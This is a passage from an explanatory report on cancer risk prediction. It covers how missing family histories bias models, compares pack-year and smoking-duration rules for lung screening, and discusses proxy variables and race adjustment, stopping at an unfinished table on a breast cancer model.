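A model needs a value for every input, and the easiest way to fill a gap is to treat it as "no family history". In many databases this happens without anyone deciding it, because an empty field and a true "no" look the same. *Colonoscopy Screening Among US Adults Aged 40 or Older* drew on two national surveys and could not determine the family history of 13,140 of 26,064 people eligible for colorectal screening. Coding all of these unknowns as "no" would have added more unsupported "no" answers than the 10,454 real ones.

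Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 people have a family history of cancer and a 3% risk, and the other 9,000 have a 1.5% risk. The first group will have 30 cancers and the second 135. The table shows what happens if a clinic fails to record some of the histories and classifies those people as having none.

| Per 10,000 people | 10% of histories unrecorded | 40% of histories unrecorded |
|---|---|---|
| People wrongly filed as "no history" | 100 | 400 |
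| Cancers among them | 3 | 12 |
| Everyone filed as "no history" | 9,100 | 9,400 |
| Cancers among everyone filed as "no history" | 138 | 147 |
| Average risk in that group | 1.52% | 1.56% |

A model trained on either set of records would pass a calibration check, even though the misclassified people have a true risk of 3%, almost double their estimate. If the programme offers extra screening at 3%, they would not be offered it.

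Suppose the two columns describe two ethnic groups with the same true risk. Extra screening for people with a recorded history would include 27 of the 165 cancers in the first group but only 18 in the second. In a calibration table, this would appear only as a difference of 0.04 percentage points in the average risk of the "no history" groups, which is too small to distinguish from chance in any realistic sample.

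### Colorectal cancer in the American South

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, looked for effects of uneven family histories in data on 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74. Most had joined the Southern Community Cohort Study through community health centres in the southeastern United States, and 69% were Black. Family history of colorectal cancer was unknown for 7.2% of Black participants and 4.4% of White participants. Black participants were also less likely to report a family history of the cancer (5.9% compared with 8.4%), even though a slightly higher share of them developed it within ten years (1.5% compared with 1.3%). A group with more cancer would normally have more affected relatives, so the researchers inferred that Black participants' histories were less complete.

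They then measured how well a recorded history predicted cancer, using an odds ratio. This divides the odds of cancer in people with a recorded history by the odds in everyone else, so a ratio of 1 means the history does not help predict cancer. After adjustment for age, the odds ratio was 1.74 in White participants and 0.98 in Black participants. The main analysis counted "don't know" answers as "no".

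Two models estimated ten-year risk from age, sex, family history, previous screening and lifestyle. The race-blind model used a single effect of family history for everyone, an odds ratio of 1.26, which was too low for White participants and too high for Black participants. It underpredicted Black participants' risk and overpredicted White participants' risk. The race-adjusted model, which added race and let the effect of family history differ between the groups, was better calibrated for both.

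Adding race to the model changed who was selected much more than it improved the accuracy of the ranking. The AUROC rose only from 0.606 to 0.613 overall, and from 0.608 to 0.611 among Black participants. But the proportion of Black participants in the half with the highest predicted risk rose from 66.1% to 74.4%, and it also rose in the top 25%, 10% and 1%. Race adjustment would therefore have given more Black patients priority for screening here, though it is controversial for other reasons.

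Zink and colleagues tested several other explanations for their result. Another factor that differs by race and affects risk could have produced it, so they added education, income and insurance to the model. Other kinds of misreporting could have weakened the predictor, so they treated "don't know" as a separate category and then grouped it with "yes". The study might also have missed some cancers, so they changed how they defined the outcome. The main finding held in each analysis.

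Even so, unrecorded histories alone can't plausibly explain an odds ratio of 0.98. In the worked example, losing 40% of histories only reduces the ratio of the two groups' risks from 2.0 to 1.9, because the 400 people wrongly counted as having no family history are a small part of a group of 9,400. For the odds ratio to fall to 0.98, many of the recorded histories would probably have to be wrong as well, or chance would have to play a part. The confidence interval for Black participants runs from 0.72 to 1.29, so a modest effect of family history remains possible.

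Race itself probably also accounted for most of the change in who ranked highest. Only 6.7% of participants had a recorded family history, and among the rest, the adjusted model gave Black participants 1.38 times the odds of cancer. The researchers attribute this gap to several causes, including unequal access to screening and care. The study is good evidence that this race-blind model underestimated Black participants' risk, but weaker evidence that missing family history was the main reason.

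### Empty fields in two hospital systems

A patient's family history can also be left out of the medical record. Chavez-Yenter, Goodman and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History*, examined the electronic records of 522,105 primary care patients at University of Utah Health and NYU Langone Health in New York. The table shows the share of patients with any family history of cancer on record.

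| Patients | Utah | New York |
|---|---|---|
| White | 42.8% | 33.8% |
| Black | 17.3% | 24.4% |
| English-speaking | 40.0% | 31.1% |
| Spanish-speaking | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| Women | 43.0% | 34.9% |
| Men | 30.8% | 23.1% |

An empty field may mean that no relative had cancer, that the patient didn't know, or that nobody asked. Doctors may also have recorded family history in free-text notes, which the researchers did not search. But real differences in relatives' cancers are unlikely to explain all of the gaps, because records of family history for any disease were also uneven. In Utah, 70.8% of White patients had some family history on record, compared with 54.3% of Black patients.

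Both systems use software that searches these records for people who may have an inherited risk of cancer. The software applies fixed rules from national guidelines. For example, it flags a patient if a parent, sibling, grandparent or other close relative had breast cancer before 45, or ovarian or pancreatic cancer at any age. Harris, Bather and colleagues (2025), in *Incomplete Family History and Meeting Algorithmic Criteria for Genetic Evaluation*, studied how the software handles incomplete data.

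The researchers had to exclude 61% of patients in Utah and 73% in New York because their records held no family history of cancer. Of the 157,207 who remained, 10% met at least one rule. After adjustment for other differences, including the number of affected relatives on record, Spanish speakers were 0.83 times as likely as English speakers to meet a rule in Utah and 0.55 times as likely in New York. Patients with a relative's age at diagnosis on record were 3.5 times as likely to meet a rule in Utah and 2.3 times as likely in New York. This is probably partly because doctors note an age when it is strikingly young. But the software also can't apply an age rule when the age is missing, and only 4.9% of the Utah patients and 10.9% of the New York patients had a relative's age at diagnosis on record.

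Harris and colleagues also concluded that incomplete documentation in Utah made no difference to which patients the software identified, but they tested this only for missing data on the patients' own age, sex, language and race. They filled in these values statistically and compared the results with those from complete records only. They did not fill in relatives' cancers because they judged that too many family histories were missing for this method to work.

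The software flagged similar shares of the Black and White patients who had a family history of cancer on record. The inequality arises earlier, because Black patients are less likely to have a history on record. If the software flags 10% of the recorded histories in each group, in Utah it will flag about 43 of every 1,000 White patients but only 17 of every 1,000 Black patients. An audit limited to patients with complete data would miss this difference.

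### What family history can't find

Even with perfect records, any rule based on family history would miss most cancers. In Frost and colleagues' study, about 79% of the women under 50 who developed breast cancer within ten years had no first- or second-degree relative with the disease. The University of Cambridge and the PHG Foundation both give this figure as 73%, but in the paper 73% is the share without a family history among women whom BOADICEA rated at raised risk. Inherited risk can also exist without a known family history. In the WISDOM trial, 30% of carriers of high-risk variants reported none.

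The table converts the study's main results into numbers per 10,000 women, about 156 of whom would develop breast cancer within ten years.

| Approach | Women assessed | Women referred | Cancers among those referred | Share of referred women who get cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICE family-history criteria | 1,100 | 140 | 7 | 4.8% |
| Full BOADICEA, only for women with a family history | 1,100 | 670 | 25 | 3.7% |
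| BOADICEA without the polygenic score, for everyone | 10,000 | 1,190 | 29 | 2.4% |
| Full BOADICEA for everyone | 10,000 | 2,650 | 54 | 2.0% |

Even the full model misses about 65% of the cancers, and the women it refers are only slightly more likely than average to get cancer (2.0% compared with about 1.6%).

The ten-year figures are a somewhat unfair test of BOADICEA. A woman could qualify for referral through her lifetime risk, her risk between 40 and 50, or her chance of carrying a BRCA mutation. Nearly all of those referred (25.2 of the 26.5 percentage points) qualified on lifetime risk, and the average age in the study was about 35. A 30-year-old whom the model correctly rates at high lifetime risk counts as a false alarm in these figures if her cancer appears at 55.

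Using BOADICEA only for women who report a family history, the second row of the table, may be the most attractive option for a service with little money. It catches more than three times as many cancers as the NICE criteria, with the same number of assessments. But a mistake in recording family history then excludes a woman completely, because her other data are never assessed. If everyone has the full assessment, a woman whose aunt's cancer is missing from her record may still qualify because of her polygenic score or other risk factors.

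All these results come from White women with unverified family histories. They also assume that every woman accepts the assessment, but 16.1% accepted it in the only published UK study to offer breast cancer risk assessment in general practice.

### Better ways to code the answers

A database should distinguish at least "yes", "no", "don't know" and "not asked", ideally for each relative, since a patient may know the medical history of her mother's family but not her father's. It should also record how many relatives the patient knows about, so that "no cancer among two relatives" doesn't look the same as "no cancer among twelve".

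The model then needs a way to handle "don't know" answers. BOADICEA accepts missing risk factors and keeps its estimates consistent with population cancer rates, in effect averaging over the possible answers. In the worked example, a person with an unknown history would get the overall average of 1.65% instead of the 1.5% for someone who truly has no family history. This works if people with unknown histories resemble everyone else. If families affected by cancer are more likely to keep quiet about illness, 1.65% is too low for people who don't know their history.

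The alternative is to treat "don't know" as a separate category and estimate its risk from the data. If 20% of the people who give that answer have a family history, their average risk is 1.8%. But the estimate may not apply at another clinic, because a "don't know" after a careful interview means something different from a skipped question. The risk associated with either can also change when a clinic starts asking better questions.

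When a person's family history is unknown, neither method raises their estimate to the 3% that a known positive history would give. That requires collecting the history.

### Better ways to collect them

The Dallas clinic sent its nine questions through an online patient portal before appointments and let staff ask anyone who hadn't responded. Of 4,355 patients, 77% answered every question. Patients finished more often in person (90%) than through the portal (75%), and Black patients' odds of finishing were 0.6 times those of White patients. Patients skipped questions that asked for the number of relatives more often than yes-or-no questions. Makhnoon and colleagues therefore suggest going back to the original wording, which asked only whether there were two or more.

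Chavez-Yenter and colleagues warn that a portal with no human follow-up could widen the gaps it is supposed to close, and they also recommend better training and prompts for staff. The Dallas results provide little evidence about language, because 99% of the patients spoke English. The accuracy figures from California and the empty fields in Utah and New York both suggest that patients who need an interpreter should be a priority.

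Staff could ask everyone a few simple questions first, then ask about ages and more distant relatives only if the answers suggest a pattern. This can save a good deal of work, because most family histories don't change a person's care. In the Scottish survey *A cross-sectional survey to estimate the prevalence of family history*, 1,324 of 7,620 respondents reported a close relative with colorectal, breast or ovarian cancer, but only 78 of them met the guidelines for referral.

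Asking more than one family member also helps. Harris and colleagues cite an Ohio study of heart disease, diabetes and related conditions, in which consulting several relatives identified 7% to 13% more affected people than relying on one. Cancer registries can fill other gaps, but only for relatives who lived in the area after the registry began, so most of a recent immigrant's relatives will be missing.

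Some reported family histories are worth verifying. *The accuracy of diagnoses as reported* (1999) reviewed 595 case notes and found that 5% of reported breast cancers and 20% of reported abdominal cancers were inaccurate. In two families the history was fictitious. Confirming the diagnoses changed the care of 23 of 213 families (11%). Checking every relative of every patient would be far too expensive for a national programme, but it makes sense before preventive surgery or years of intensive scans.

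Statistical methods can compensate for some of the remaining errors. Braun, Gorfine and colleagues (2014), in *Extending Mendelian Risk Prediction Models to Handle Misreported Family History*, used a separate set of families with verified histories to measure how often reports were wrong, and adjusted BRCAPRO accordingly. *Prediction of Hereditary Cancers Using Neural Networks* (2021) found that neural networks could outperform BRCAPRO when the histories contained misreported diagnoses, even though BRCAPRO has the laws of inheritance built in. Both approaches need data with the same kinds of error as the clinic's own. A correction based on data from fluent English speakers would probably be too small for patients with limited English.

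A programme can estimate how many family histories it is missing by interviewing a random sample of people recorded as having none. In the worked example, 500 careful interviews would find about 21 people with a family history if the clinic had missed 40% of histories, but only about 5 if it had missed 10%. Sampling each language and ethnic group separately would reveal the difference that the calibration check could not, at least for cancers that someone in the family knows about.

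## Using smoking and other lifestyle data

Lifestyle questions can be hard to answer accurately, even though people usually know more about their own habits than about a relative's cancer. Habits change over the decades in which a cancer develops, and people forget the details. Some are also ashamed of their habits and may not report them accurately.

### What each habit adds

Smoking is by far the most informative lifestyle factor. In its *Final Recommendation Statement* (2021) on lung screening, the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an expert panel that recommends preventive care, attributes about 90% of lung cancers to smoking and puts smokers' risk at about 20 times that of non-smokers. Other habits have much smaller effects, and each has its own sources of error.

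| Factor | Main links with cancer | Usual record | Common errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Lung, mouth, throat, bladder and others | Cigarettes a day, years smoked, date of quitting | Rounding, understatement, missing quit dates |
| Alcohol | Mouth, throat, oesophagus, liver, bowel, breast | Drinks or units a week | Understatement, forgotten heavy sessions |
| Weight | Bowel, womb, and breast after menopause | Body mass index, measured or self-reported | Understatement, old measurements |
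| Physical activity | Modestly lower risk of bowel and breast cancer | Questionnaire | Overstatement |
| Reproductive history | Early periods, late menopause and late or no childbirth raise breast cancer risk | Questionnaire, maternity records | Poor recall of age at first period, answers that predate menopause |

Suppose a habit raises breast cancer risk by 10%, half of women have it, and the average ten-year risk is 1.5%. The model then estimates a risk of 1.57% for women with the habit and 1.43% for the others, so the habit alone moves nobody near a 3% threshold. If the model includes five such habits, unrelated to one another, it estimates 1.9% for a woman with all of them and 1.2% for a woman with none. These factors mostly matter for women who are already close to the threshold because of family history or genes.

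Recording errors shrink the apparent effects further. If a habit doubles risk from 1% to 2%, half of people have it, and the records misclassify 20% of each group, the recorded risks are 1.2% and 1.8%, so the habit appears to raise risk only 1.5 times. If the records are less accurate for one ethnic group, the apparent effect shrinks more in that group, much as it does with family history.

### Causes and stand-ins

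Tobacco smoke causes lung cancer by damaging the DNA in lung cells, and quitting smoking lowers a person's future risk. A proxy variable, by contrast, stands in for something unmeasured, and may track it less well in some groups. For example, the USPSTF notes that people with less education get more lung cancer, and PLCOm2012, a widely used lung cancer risk model, includes education among its inputs. Leaving school early doesn't itself harm the lungs, so earning a diploma would not by itself lower a patient's risk. Education probably stands in for dust and fumes at work, polluted air at home, and smoking that the questionnaire failed to capture.

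A model can predict well from proxies as long as their link with the real cause holds. Its predictions become less accurate when a programme uses it where that link is weaker.

Some variables, such as body weight, both affect cancer risk and act as proxies for other factors. Excess body fat raises the risk of several cancers, but a low weight can reflect heavy smoking or a tumour that is already causing weight loss.

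### The arithmetic of pack-years

Pack-years are the usual summary of a smoking history. They equal the number of 20-cigarette packs smoked per day multiplied by the number of years of smoking. One pack a day for 20 years and two packs a day for 10 years both make 20 pack-years, as the American Cancer Society's *New Lung Cancer Screening Guidelines Urge More to Get LDCT* explains. The USPSTF recommends a yearly low-dose CT scan for people aged 50 to 80 who have at least 20 pack-years and either still smoke or quit within the past 15 years.

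A woman of 52 who has smoked ten cigarettes a day since she was 16 has 18 pack-years, so she will not reach the 20 needed to qualify until she is 56. A man of 52 who smoked forty a day between the ages of 30 and 40 has 20 pack-years and qualifies now.

Doubling the number of cigarettes smoked per day raises pack-years as much as doubling the years of smoking. But according to Medical Xpress (2024), earlier studies tied lung cancer risk more strongly to duration than to intensity. If, for illustration, risk rose in proportion to the number smoked per day and to the cube of the years smoked, the woman's smoking would carry about twelve times the risk of the man's.

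Potter (2024), in *Pack-Year Smoking History*, traces the use of pack-years in screening rules to precedent. The National Lung Screening Trial, which established that CT screening reduces lung cancer deaths, used them to select its participants. It required 30 pack-years and would have turned away both of our smokers. The other large trial, NELSON in the Netherlands and Belgium, admitted people who had smoked ten cigarettes a day for more than 30 years, or fifteen a day for more than 25, and had not quit more than ten years earlier. NELSON would have accepted the woman and refused the man. It recorded 25% fewer lung cancer deaths with screening, so the US rule excludes some people whom a successful trial included. (Most NELSON participants had smoked more than she has, with a median of 38 pack-years.)

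The rule also works unevenly across groups. Black Americans who smoke tend to smoke fewer cigarettes a day than White Americans who smoke, yet have a higher risk of lung cancer, especially among lighter smokers. The USPSTF cites an analysis of the Southern Community Cohort Study in which 32% of Black smokers who developed lung cancer would have qualified for screening under the earlier rule, compared with 56% of White smokers. That rule required at least 30 pack-years of smoking and a minimum age of 55. The USPSTF lowered both limits in 2021, partly to narrow this gap.

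When screening requires 20 pack-years, small errors in a smoking history can decide who qualifies. A woman who has smoked 15 cigarettes a day for 28 years has 21 pack-years and qualifies. If she remembers smoking 14 a day, her total comes to 19.6 and she doesn't. If the clinic relies on a record from four years ago, it will calculate only 18. A rule that required 20 years of smoking, regardless of amount, would include her in all three cases.

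### Counting years instead

Su and colleagues (2025), in *Eligibility and Prognostic Performance*, tested eligibility based on years of smoking in 105,261 current and former smokers in California and Hawaii. They had joined a long-running study between 1993 and 1996, aged 45 to 75, and 1,464 of them developed lung cancer within six years. The team chose a minimum of 30 years of smoking because it made roughly as many people eligible as the US rule. They also tested an updated version of PLCOm2012, using a six-year risk threshold of 1.1% to match the 30-year rule's overall eligibility. Wong and Dowling (2025), in *Duration-based lung cancer screening may reduce racial disparities in eligibility*, report the results by group.

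| | US rule | 30 years of smoking | Risk model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible, everyone | 24.0% | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| Eligible, White | 30.2% | 28.8% | 31.3% |
| Eligible, African American | 21.4% | 30.4% | 39.3% |
| Eligible, Latino | 15.7% | 25.1% | 14.4% |
| Sensitivity, everyone | 57.7% | 66.1% | 72.0% |
| Sensitivity, African American | 44.0% | 60.9% | Above 60.9% |
| Sensitivity, Latino | 53.5% | 69.8% | 59.7% |
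| Specificity, everyone | 76.5% | 73.0% | 73.1% |

The 30-year rule nearly closed the eligibility gaps and covered more of the cancers in every group. Specificity fell because more people qualified, but efficiency stayed about the same. Both rules select about 30 people for each cancer among them, so the people added by the 30-year rule have about the same average risk as those the US rule selects.

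The risk model did even better overall, selecting about 27 people per cancer, but it widened the gap between Latino and White smokers. It made fewer Latinos eligible than the US rule does, yet included a larger share of their cancers (59.7% compared with 53.5%). Comparing only the share of places each group received would therefore make the model look worse for Latinos than the US rule, even though it would have missed fewer of their cancers. The 30-year rule would have missed even fewer, but it would have required scanning many more people.

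Smoking patterns have changed since the 1990s, and the study could not measure overdiagnosis. More recent data support the switch to duration but also show that the results depend heavily on the minimum number of years chosen. AuntMinnie's *Years-smoked criteria may improve lung cancer screening eligibility* describes an analysis by Lauren Kearney and colleagues of a 2024 national survey representing 57 million Americans who had ever smoked. The team estimated how much life each person would gain from screening, then counted how many of those with the most to gain would qualify under each rule. The US rule covers 11.4 million people and includes 77% of this high-benefit group. A minimum of 40 years of smoking does better on both counts, covering about 10 million people and including 85% of the group. A 30-year minimum covers about 20 million and includes 97%. Lowering it to 20 years adds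 another 12 million people and raises the share to 99%.

The benefit figures come from a model that estimates each person's lung cancer risk. If that model gives heavy weight to years smoked, as lung cancer risk models generally do, the analysis will favour duration to some extent. This objection applies less to the comparison among 20, 30 and 40 years.

A minimum of 20 years of smoking has attracted the most attention in the United States. The ASCO Post's *Lung Cancer Screening Eligibility* reports that in the Black Women's Health Study, this minimum would have raised the share of women eligible for screening from 13.9% to 29.1%, and the share of those with lung cancer who qualified from 42.5% to 63.8%. Since 2.2% of the women developed lung cancer, the current rule selects about 15 women for each cancer, and the 20-year minimum would add about 32 women for each additional cancer.

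Brendan Heiden of Washington University in St. Louis and his colleagues studied the same minimum in more than 980,000 US veterans. According to MDedge's *Simpler Screening Criteria Could Catch More Lung Cancers*, the share of cancers missed fell from 13% to 4% overall, from 25% to 6% among Black veterans and from 22% to 7% among women. Heiden argued that the rule was not merely adding low-risk smokers, because the people eligible under it had an average five-year risk of 1.59%, eleven times that of people who never smoked. But that average includes the heavy smokers who already qualify. The rule would raise eligibility from 68% to 87% of veterans who had smoked, and the newly eligible account for about 9% of the cancers. Their five-year risk therefore works out at roughly 0.7%, which is well above a never-smoker's but less than half the average Heiden gave.

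Katharine Rendle of the University of Pennsylvania, who discussed the study at the conference, called smoking duration promising but wanted to see cutoffs of 30 and 40 years tested, along with the life-years gained. On current evidence, a 30-year cutoff looks like the best simple rule, although no trial has compared it with pack-years.

### The US rule in late 2026

The 2021 rule still stands. In November 2026, the USPSTF met to consider recommendations for the first time since March 2025. *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (AcademyHealth, 2026) lists the three drafts it considered, and none concerned lung cancer. Most insurers must cover any service the panel grades A or B, and lung screening has a B. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, uses the same smoking criteria but has an upper age limit of 77, according to the American Lung Association's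 *USPSTF Lung Cancer Screening Recommendation Toolkit*.

The National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of cancer centres, has added an option to screen anyone who has smoked for 20 years, regardless of pack-years, though in a category it reserves for weaker evidence. Noguchi (2026), in *Advocates fight for expanded lung cancer screening guidelines*, reports that advocates want to count risks other than smoking, such as family history and radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into homes.

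Loosening screening criteria can widen racial gaps in eligibility. In 2023 the American Cancer Society dropped the 15-year limit on time since quitting smoking. Black Health's *ACS 2023 Lung Cancer Screening Widened Black-White Disparity* reports a study of former smokers who later developed lung cancer, in which the change widened the gap in screening eligibility between White and Black people from 7 to 12 percentage points. The change mainly helped people who had quit long ago, and more of them were White.

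The USPSTF has so far declined to replace its rule with a risk model. In 2021 it judged that nobody had shown that using a model in ordinary primary care led to better outcomes, and it worried that a complicated calculation would deter doctors from offering a test that few people take up. The case for models has strengthened since. HealthDay's *Risk-Based Strategies Superior to USPSTF Criteria for Lung Cancer Screening* (2026) describes the most recent evidence, a comparison of 16 models in 12 US cohorts.

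### Postcodes, appointments and scans

Doctors and patients can see pack-years and dispute them, but other proxies are harder to notice. Several British risk calculators convert a postcode into a deprivation score, which describes the area rather than the person. A wealthy non-smoker and a poor heavy smoker on the same street get the same deprivation score, and moving house can change a person's risk estimate.

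Higher income can be associated with lower rates of some cancers and higher rates of others. People on low incomes smoke more, which raises their risk of lung cancer. Richer women are more likely to attend mammograms, so a link between higher income and breast cancer may partly reflect who gets diagnosed.

Using the number of appointments is more troublesome. Suppose a model adds 0.2 percentage points of risk for each visit to a doctor in the past year. Two otherwise identical women would each score 2.5% before their visits are counted. One goes four times and scores 3.3%. The other goes once because she can't get time off work, and scores 2.7%. If the threshold is 3%, the programme offers extra screening only to the woman who already sees her doctor often.

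Test orders have a similar weakness. A doctor who orders a chest X-ray often suspects something, so the order helps predict cancer even without the result. But it adds nothing for people no doctor has examined, and screening programmes exist largely to reach them.

Image-based models can use patient traits that nobody entered. Gaur, Vitale and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening*, cite evidence that the CT model Sybil can accurately identify a person's sex, height, weight and smoking status from a scan. They raise the possibility of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on such a trait because it happened to correlate with cancer in the training data. Sybil's ability to identify these traits doesn't prove that its risk scores depend on them. Some dependence on smoking status would be reasonable, since smoke damage visible in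 the lungs may reflect past exposure more accurately than a patient's memory.

### Finding out what a model relies on

When a model relies too much on a proxy, either people's scores tend to change with their access to care while their health stays the same, or the model's accuracy tends to fall sharply at a new site. In the invented example below, which shows the second problem, a hospital where patients pay for visits adopts a model that used frequent attendance to predict cancer at a hospital where visits are free.

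| | Free visits | Paid visits |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent attenders | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Cancers among them | 80 (4.0%) | 40 (2.0%) |
| Other people | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Cancers among them | 120 (1.5%) | 160 (2.0%) |
| AUROC of attendance alone | 0.60 | 0.50 |

People come to the first hospital more often when they feel ill, but to the second more often when they can afford it, and attendance at the second predicts nothing.

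A fall in AUROC at a new site doesn't by itself show that a particular variable caused it, because a narrower range of ages would also lower AUROC. Analysts can separate the explanations by building a second model without the suspect variable and testing both models at both sites. If only the full model performs worse at the new site, the variable is the likely reason. Sybil has passed a basic version of this check, with good results at hospitals in the United States and Taiwan.

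Removing a variable is also useful at the original site, provided that analysts check who gets selected as well as accuracy, and judge the result against an outcome less affected by access to care. The earlier studies of health spending and undiagnosed diabetes found that whether removal helps can depend on the label. The method can also give false comfort. If a developer deletes income but keeps postcode and education, the model can recover most of the information that income provided, so developers have to remove related variables together.

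Analysts cannot remove smoking from an image model's input as a separate variable, but they can compare people of the same age and smoking history. If the model ranks cancer risk well across all smokers but hardly better than chance among people with similar histories, its rankings mostly reflect smoking history.

Another test is to estimate the variable's effect separately in each group, as Zink's team did for family history. For pack-years, this means comparing cancer rates between Black and White people with similar smoking histories, such as 15 to 20 pack-years. If the rates differ, the same pack-year cutoff corresponds to a different level of risk in each group.

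Gaur and colleagues looked for the source of Sybil's weaknesses by comparing it with a second model that other researchers had trained on similar participants from the same trial. A weakness in both models probably comes from the data, while a weakness in only one probably comes from how its developers built it. They also checked whether differences in clinical risk factors could explain the gaps, and found that these differences could not explain Sybil's uneven accuracy by sex.

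### Shame, insurers and honest answers

The lung cancer specialist Lecia Sequist told The Hospitalist that most people play down their smoking when a clinic asks a lot of questions about it, because they feel ashamed. This is one doctor's impression, not a measurement. Researchers can identify people who falsely deny that they currently smoke by testing for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. But cotinine clears within days, so the test can't verify how much someone smoked years ago.

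People also have a financial reason to understate their smoking. US law lets many health insurers charge tobacco users up to 50% more, and life insurers commonly charge smokers more too. The screening rule gives some people a reason to overstate it, since a person with 19 pack-years can get a free scan by reporting 20. A model built on answers from research volunteers, who had nothing to gain or lose by misreporting, may be badly calibrated when the answers determine someone's care or premiums.

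Dishonest answers also make risk estimates less accurate for people who answer honestly. If some heavy smokers describe themselves as light smokers, the estimate for light smokers becomes slightly too high for those who really are, and is still far too low for the heavy smokers.

Sequist expected the American Cancer Society's simpler criteria to reduce stigma because they require fewer questions. The same argument favours using smoking duration rather than pack-years, because people don't have to say how many cigarettes they smoked a day.

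### Blame or help

Critics fear that lifestyle scoring sorts patients into those who brought cancer on themselves and those who didn't. Only 15% to 20% of eligible Americans get lung screening, and shame may be part of the reason, along with cost, distance and doctors who never mention screening. Calling these risk factors "lifestyle" also implies more choice than people have. Many smokers became addicted as teenagers, and breast cancer models count childlessness as a risk factor whatever the reason for it. People who never smoked have a different complaint, which is that the lung screening rule excludes them. If smoking causes 90% of lung cancers, about 23,000 of the 228,820 Americans diagnosed in 2020 had cancer with some other cause.

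Supporters reply that a smoking rule directs an effective service to people who need it, many of them poor. The USPSTF also wants every current smoker in a screening programme to get help with quitting. Ignoring smoking would not spread the benefit fairly. In the veterans' data, about one in 63 people who met the 20-year rule developed lung cancer over five years, compared with about one in 714 people who had never smoked. Selecting people who never smoked would therefore expose many more people to the risk of false alarms for each cancer.

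Supporters of using lifestyle data have the better argument when the score is used only to offer people more care. Their argument is weaker when a programme uses people's answers about smoking and other habits to deny them something, or when an insurer can obtain those answers.

### What patients have agreed to

A woman who tells her doctor how much she smokes, perhaps because she wants help to stop, has not necessarily agreed to let a screening programme use her answer to rank her risk. The law often doesn't require her agreement, since health services can usually process records for patient care on other legal grounds. But the programme depends on frank answers, and patients may be less frank after learning that their information was used in a way they didn't expect.

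Consent is even less clear for images. Someone who agrees to a CT scan to look for cancer probably doesn't expect software to infer her weight or whether she smokes. The programme needs to decide beforehand whether her doctor will see an inference that contradicts what she told the clinic, whether it will enter her record, and who can request the record later.

A questionnaire can state who will see the answers and offer "prefer not to say" as a reply. The database should store that reply separately, because a smoker who declines to answer and is recorded as a non-smoker gets a falsely low score. For the same reason, it should keep "don't know" apart from "no" in a family history. A smoker's freedom to refuse is still limited, because under the current US rule a person without a recorded smoking history can't qualify for a scan.

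## Deciding whether the model should use race, ethnicity or ancestry

Race is the most disputed proxy variable in risk models. Cancer rates in the United States differ considerably between racial groups, partly for reasons that no questionnaire captures, so a model that omits race may underestimate risk in a group with higher rates. But including it, a practice known as race adjustment, may reduce some people's access to screening because of the race they reported.

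Race and ethnicity are social categories, such as Black or Hispanic, that people usually report themselves. Genetic ancestry describes which populations a person's ancestors came from, and laboratories estimate it from DNA. The two overlap, but neither is a reliable substitute for the other.

### The options

Suppose 9,000 people in Group A have an average risk of 2% and 1,000 people in Group B have an average risk of 3%, which makes 210 cancers in all. If a model leaves out the group and no other input distinguishes the two, its average prediction is 2.1% for both groups. That is nearly right for Group A but 30% too low for Group B. If screening starts at a predicted risk of 2.5%, a typical member of Group B would not be offered it.

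Adding the group as an input raises Group B's average estimate to 3%. Developers can also let the effect of every risk factor vary by group, or build a separate model for each group, but small groups rarely have enough cancer cases for either approach to work well.

Developers can also try to measure the risk factor that the group label stands in for. Suppose half of Group B worked with dangerous dust and have a 4% risk, while the other half have the same 2% risk as Group A. If the model uses answers to a question about dust exposure, it can estimate everyone's risk correctly. If it uses the group label instead, it assigns everyone in Group B a 3% risk, which is too low for the exposed half and too high for the rest.

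Developers could also build the model without the group and recalibrate it afterwards, multiplying Group B's estimates by 30/21, or about 1.43. This still uses the group, so it is open to the same objections as including it from the start. Updating a model for the whole population is less contentious and can also help. Choi, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Model–Based Lung Cancer Screening and Racial and Ethnic Disparities*, tested a recalibrated lung cancer model on 105,261 people who had smoked. Under the 2021 US rule, African Americans' eligibility for screening, relative to how often each group got lung cancer, was 53% lower than White people's. Selection by the model narrowed that gap.

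### The case for leaving race out

Opponents of race adjustment can cite cases in which it harmed patients. Landy, Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models for Lung Cancer*, describe race-specific rules for kidney and lung function that kept some patients from a diagnosis, and so from care. The kidney formula gave Black patients a higher estimated kidney function than White patients with the same blood result. According to Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, a race-free equation has largely replaced it, partly because of concern that the old one lowered Black patients' priority for transplants. The American Heart Association's newest equations for heart disease also leave race out.

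These examples show that race adjustment can do harm, but the harm depends on whether the adjustment raises or lowers a group's estimated risk. The kidney formula made Black patients look healthier. In models of lung cancer and advanced breast cancer, including race raises Black patients' estimated risk, so fewer of them would qualify for screening if it were removed. The same models lower the estimates of many Asian and Hispanic people, who could reasonably object as Black kidney patients did.

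Race is a social category, not a biological one, as opponents also argue, but it can predict cancer without causing it, as education does in lung cancer models. Landy and colleagues suggest that among smokers, race may stand in for factors such as pollution, poor access to care and menthol cigarettes, which people can inhale more deeply. In one study they cite, Black smokers took in 30% more nicotine per cigarette. But these links vary from place to place, so an estimate derived from African Americans may be wrong for a Londoner whose parents came from Nigeria. PLCOm2012's developers have produced a version without race for use outside the United States.

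The categories are also crude. Kerlikowske and colleagues could not separate Pacific Islander women, who have a raised risk of advanced disease, from other groups in their breast cancer data. *Threshold-Based Overlap of Breast Cancer High-Risk Classification*, a 2025 study of 180,398 women, applied Chinese incidence rates to all its participants of Asian ancestry. An average can be well calibrated for a broad group as a whole but wrong for most of the communities within it.

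Coots and colleagues also raise the concern that race-based estimates may encourage doctors and patients to see racial differences in health as innate. Calibration checks cannot resolve this concern. A programme can reduce the danger by explaining that race stands in for unmeasured causes, but some patients will still object to being asked their race and having the answer change their result.

### What removal does to a breast cancer model

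Kerlikowske's team removed race and ethnicity from the US model that predicts advanced breast cancer. The table shows the results for women who have a mammogram every year. Those at intermediate or high risk might be offered extra imaging.

| | Race included | Race removed |
|---|---|---|
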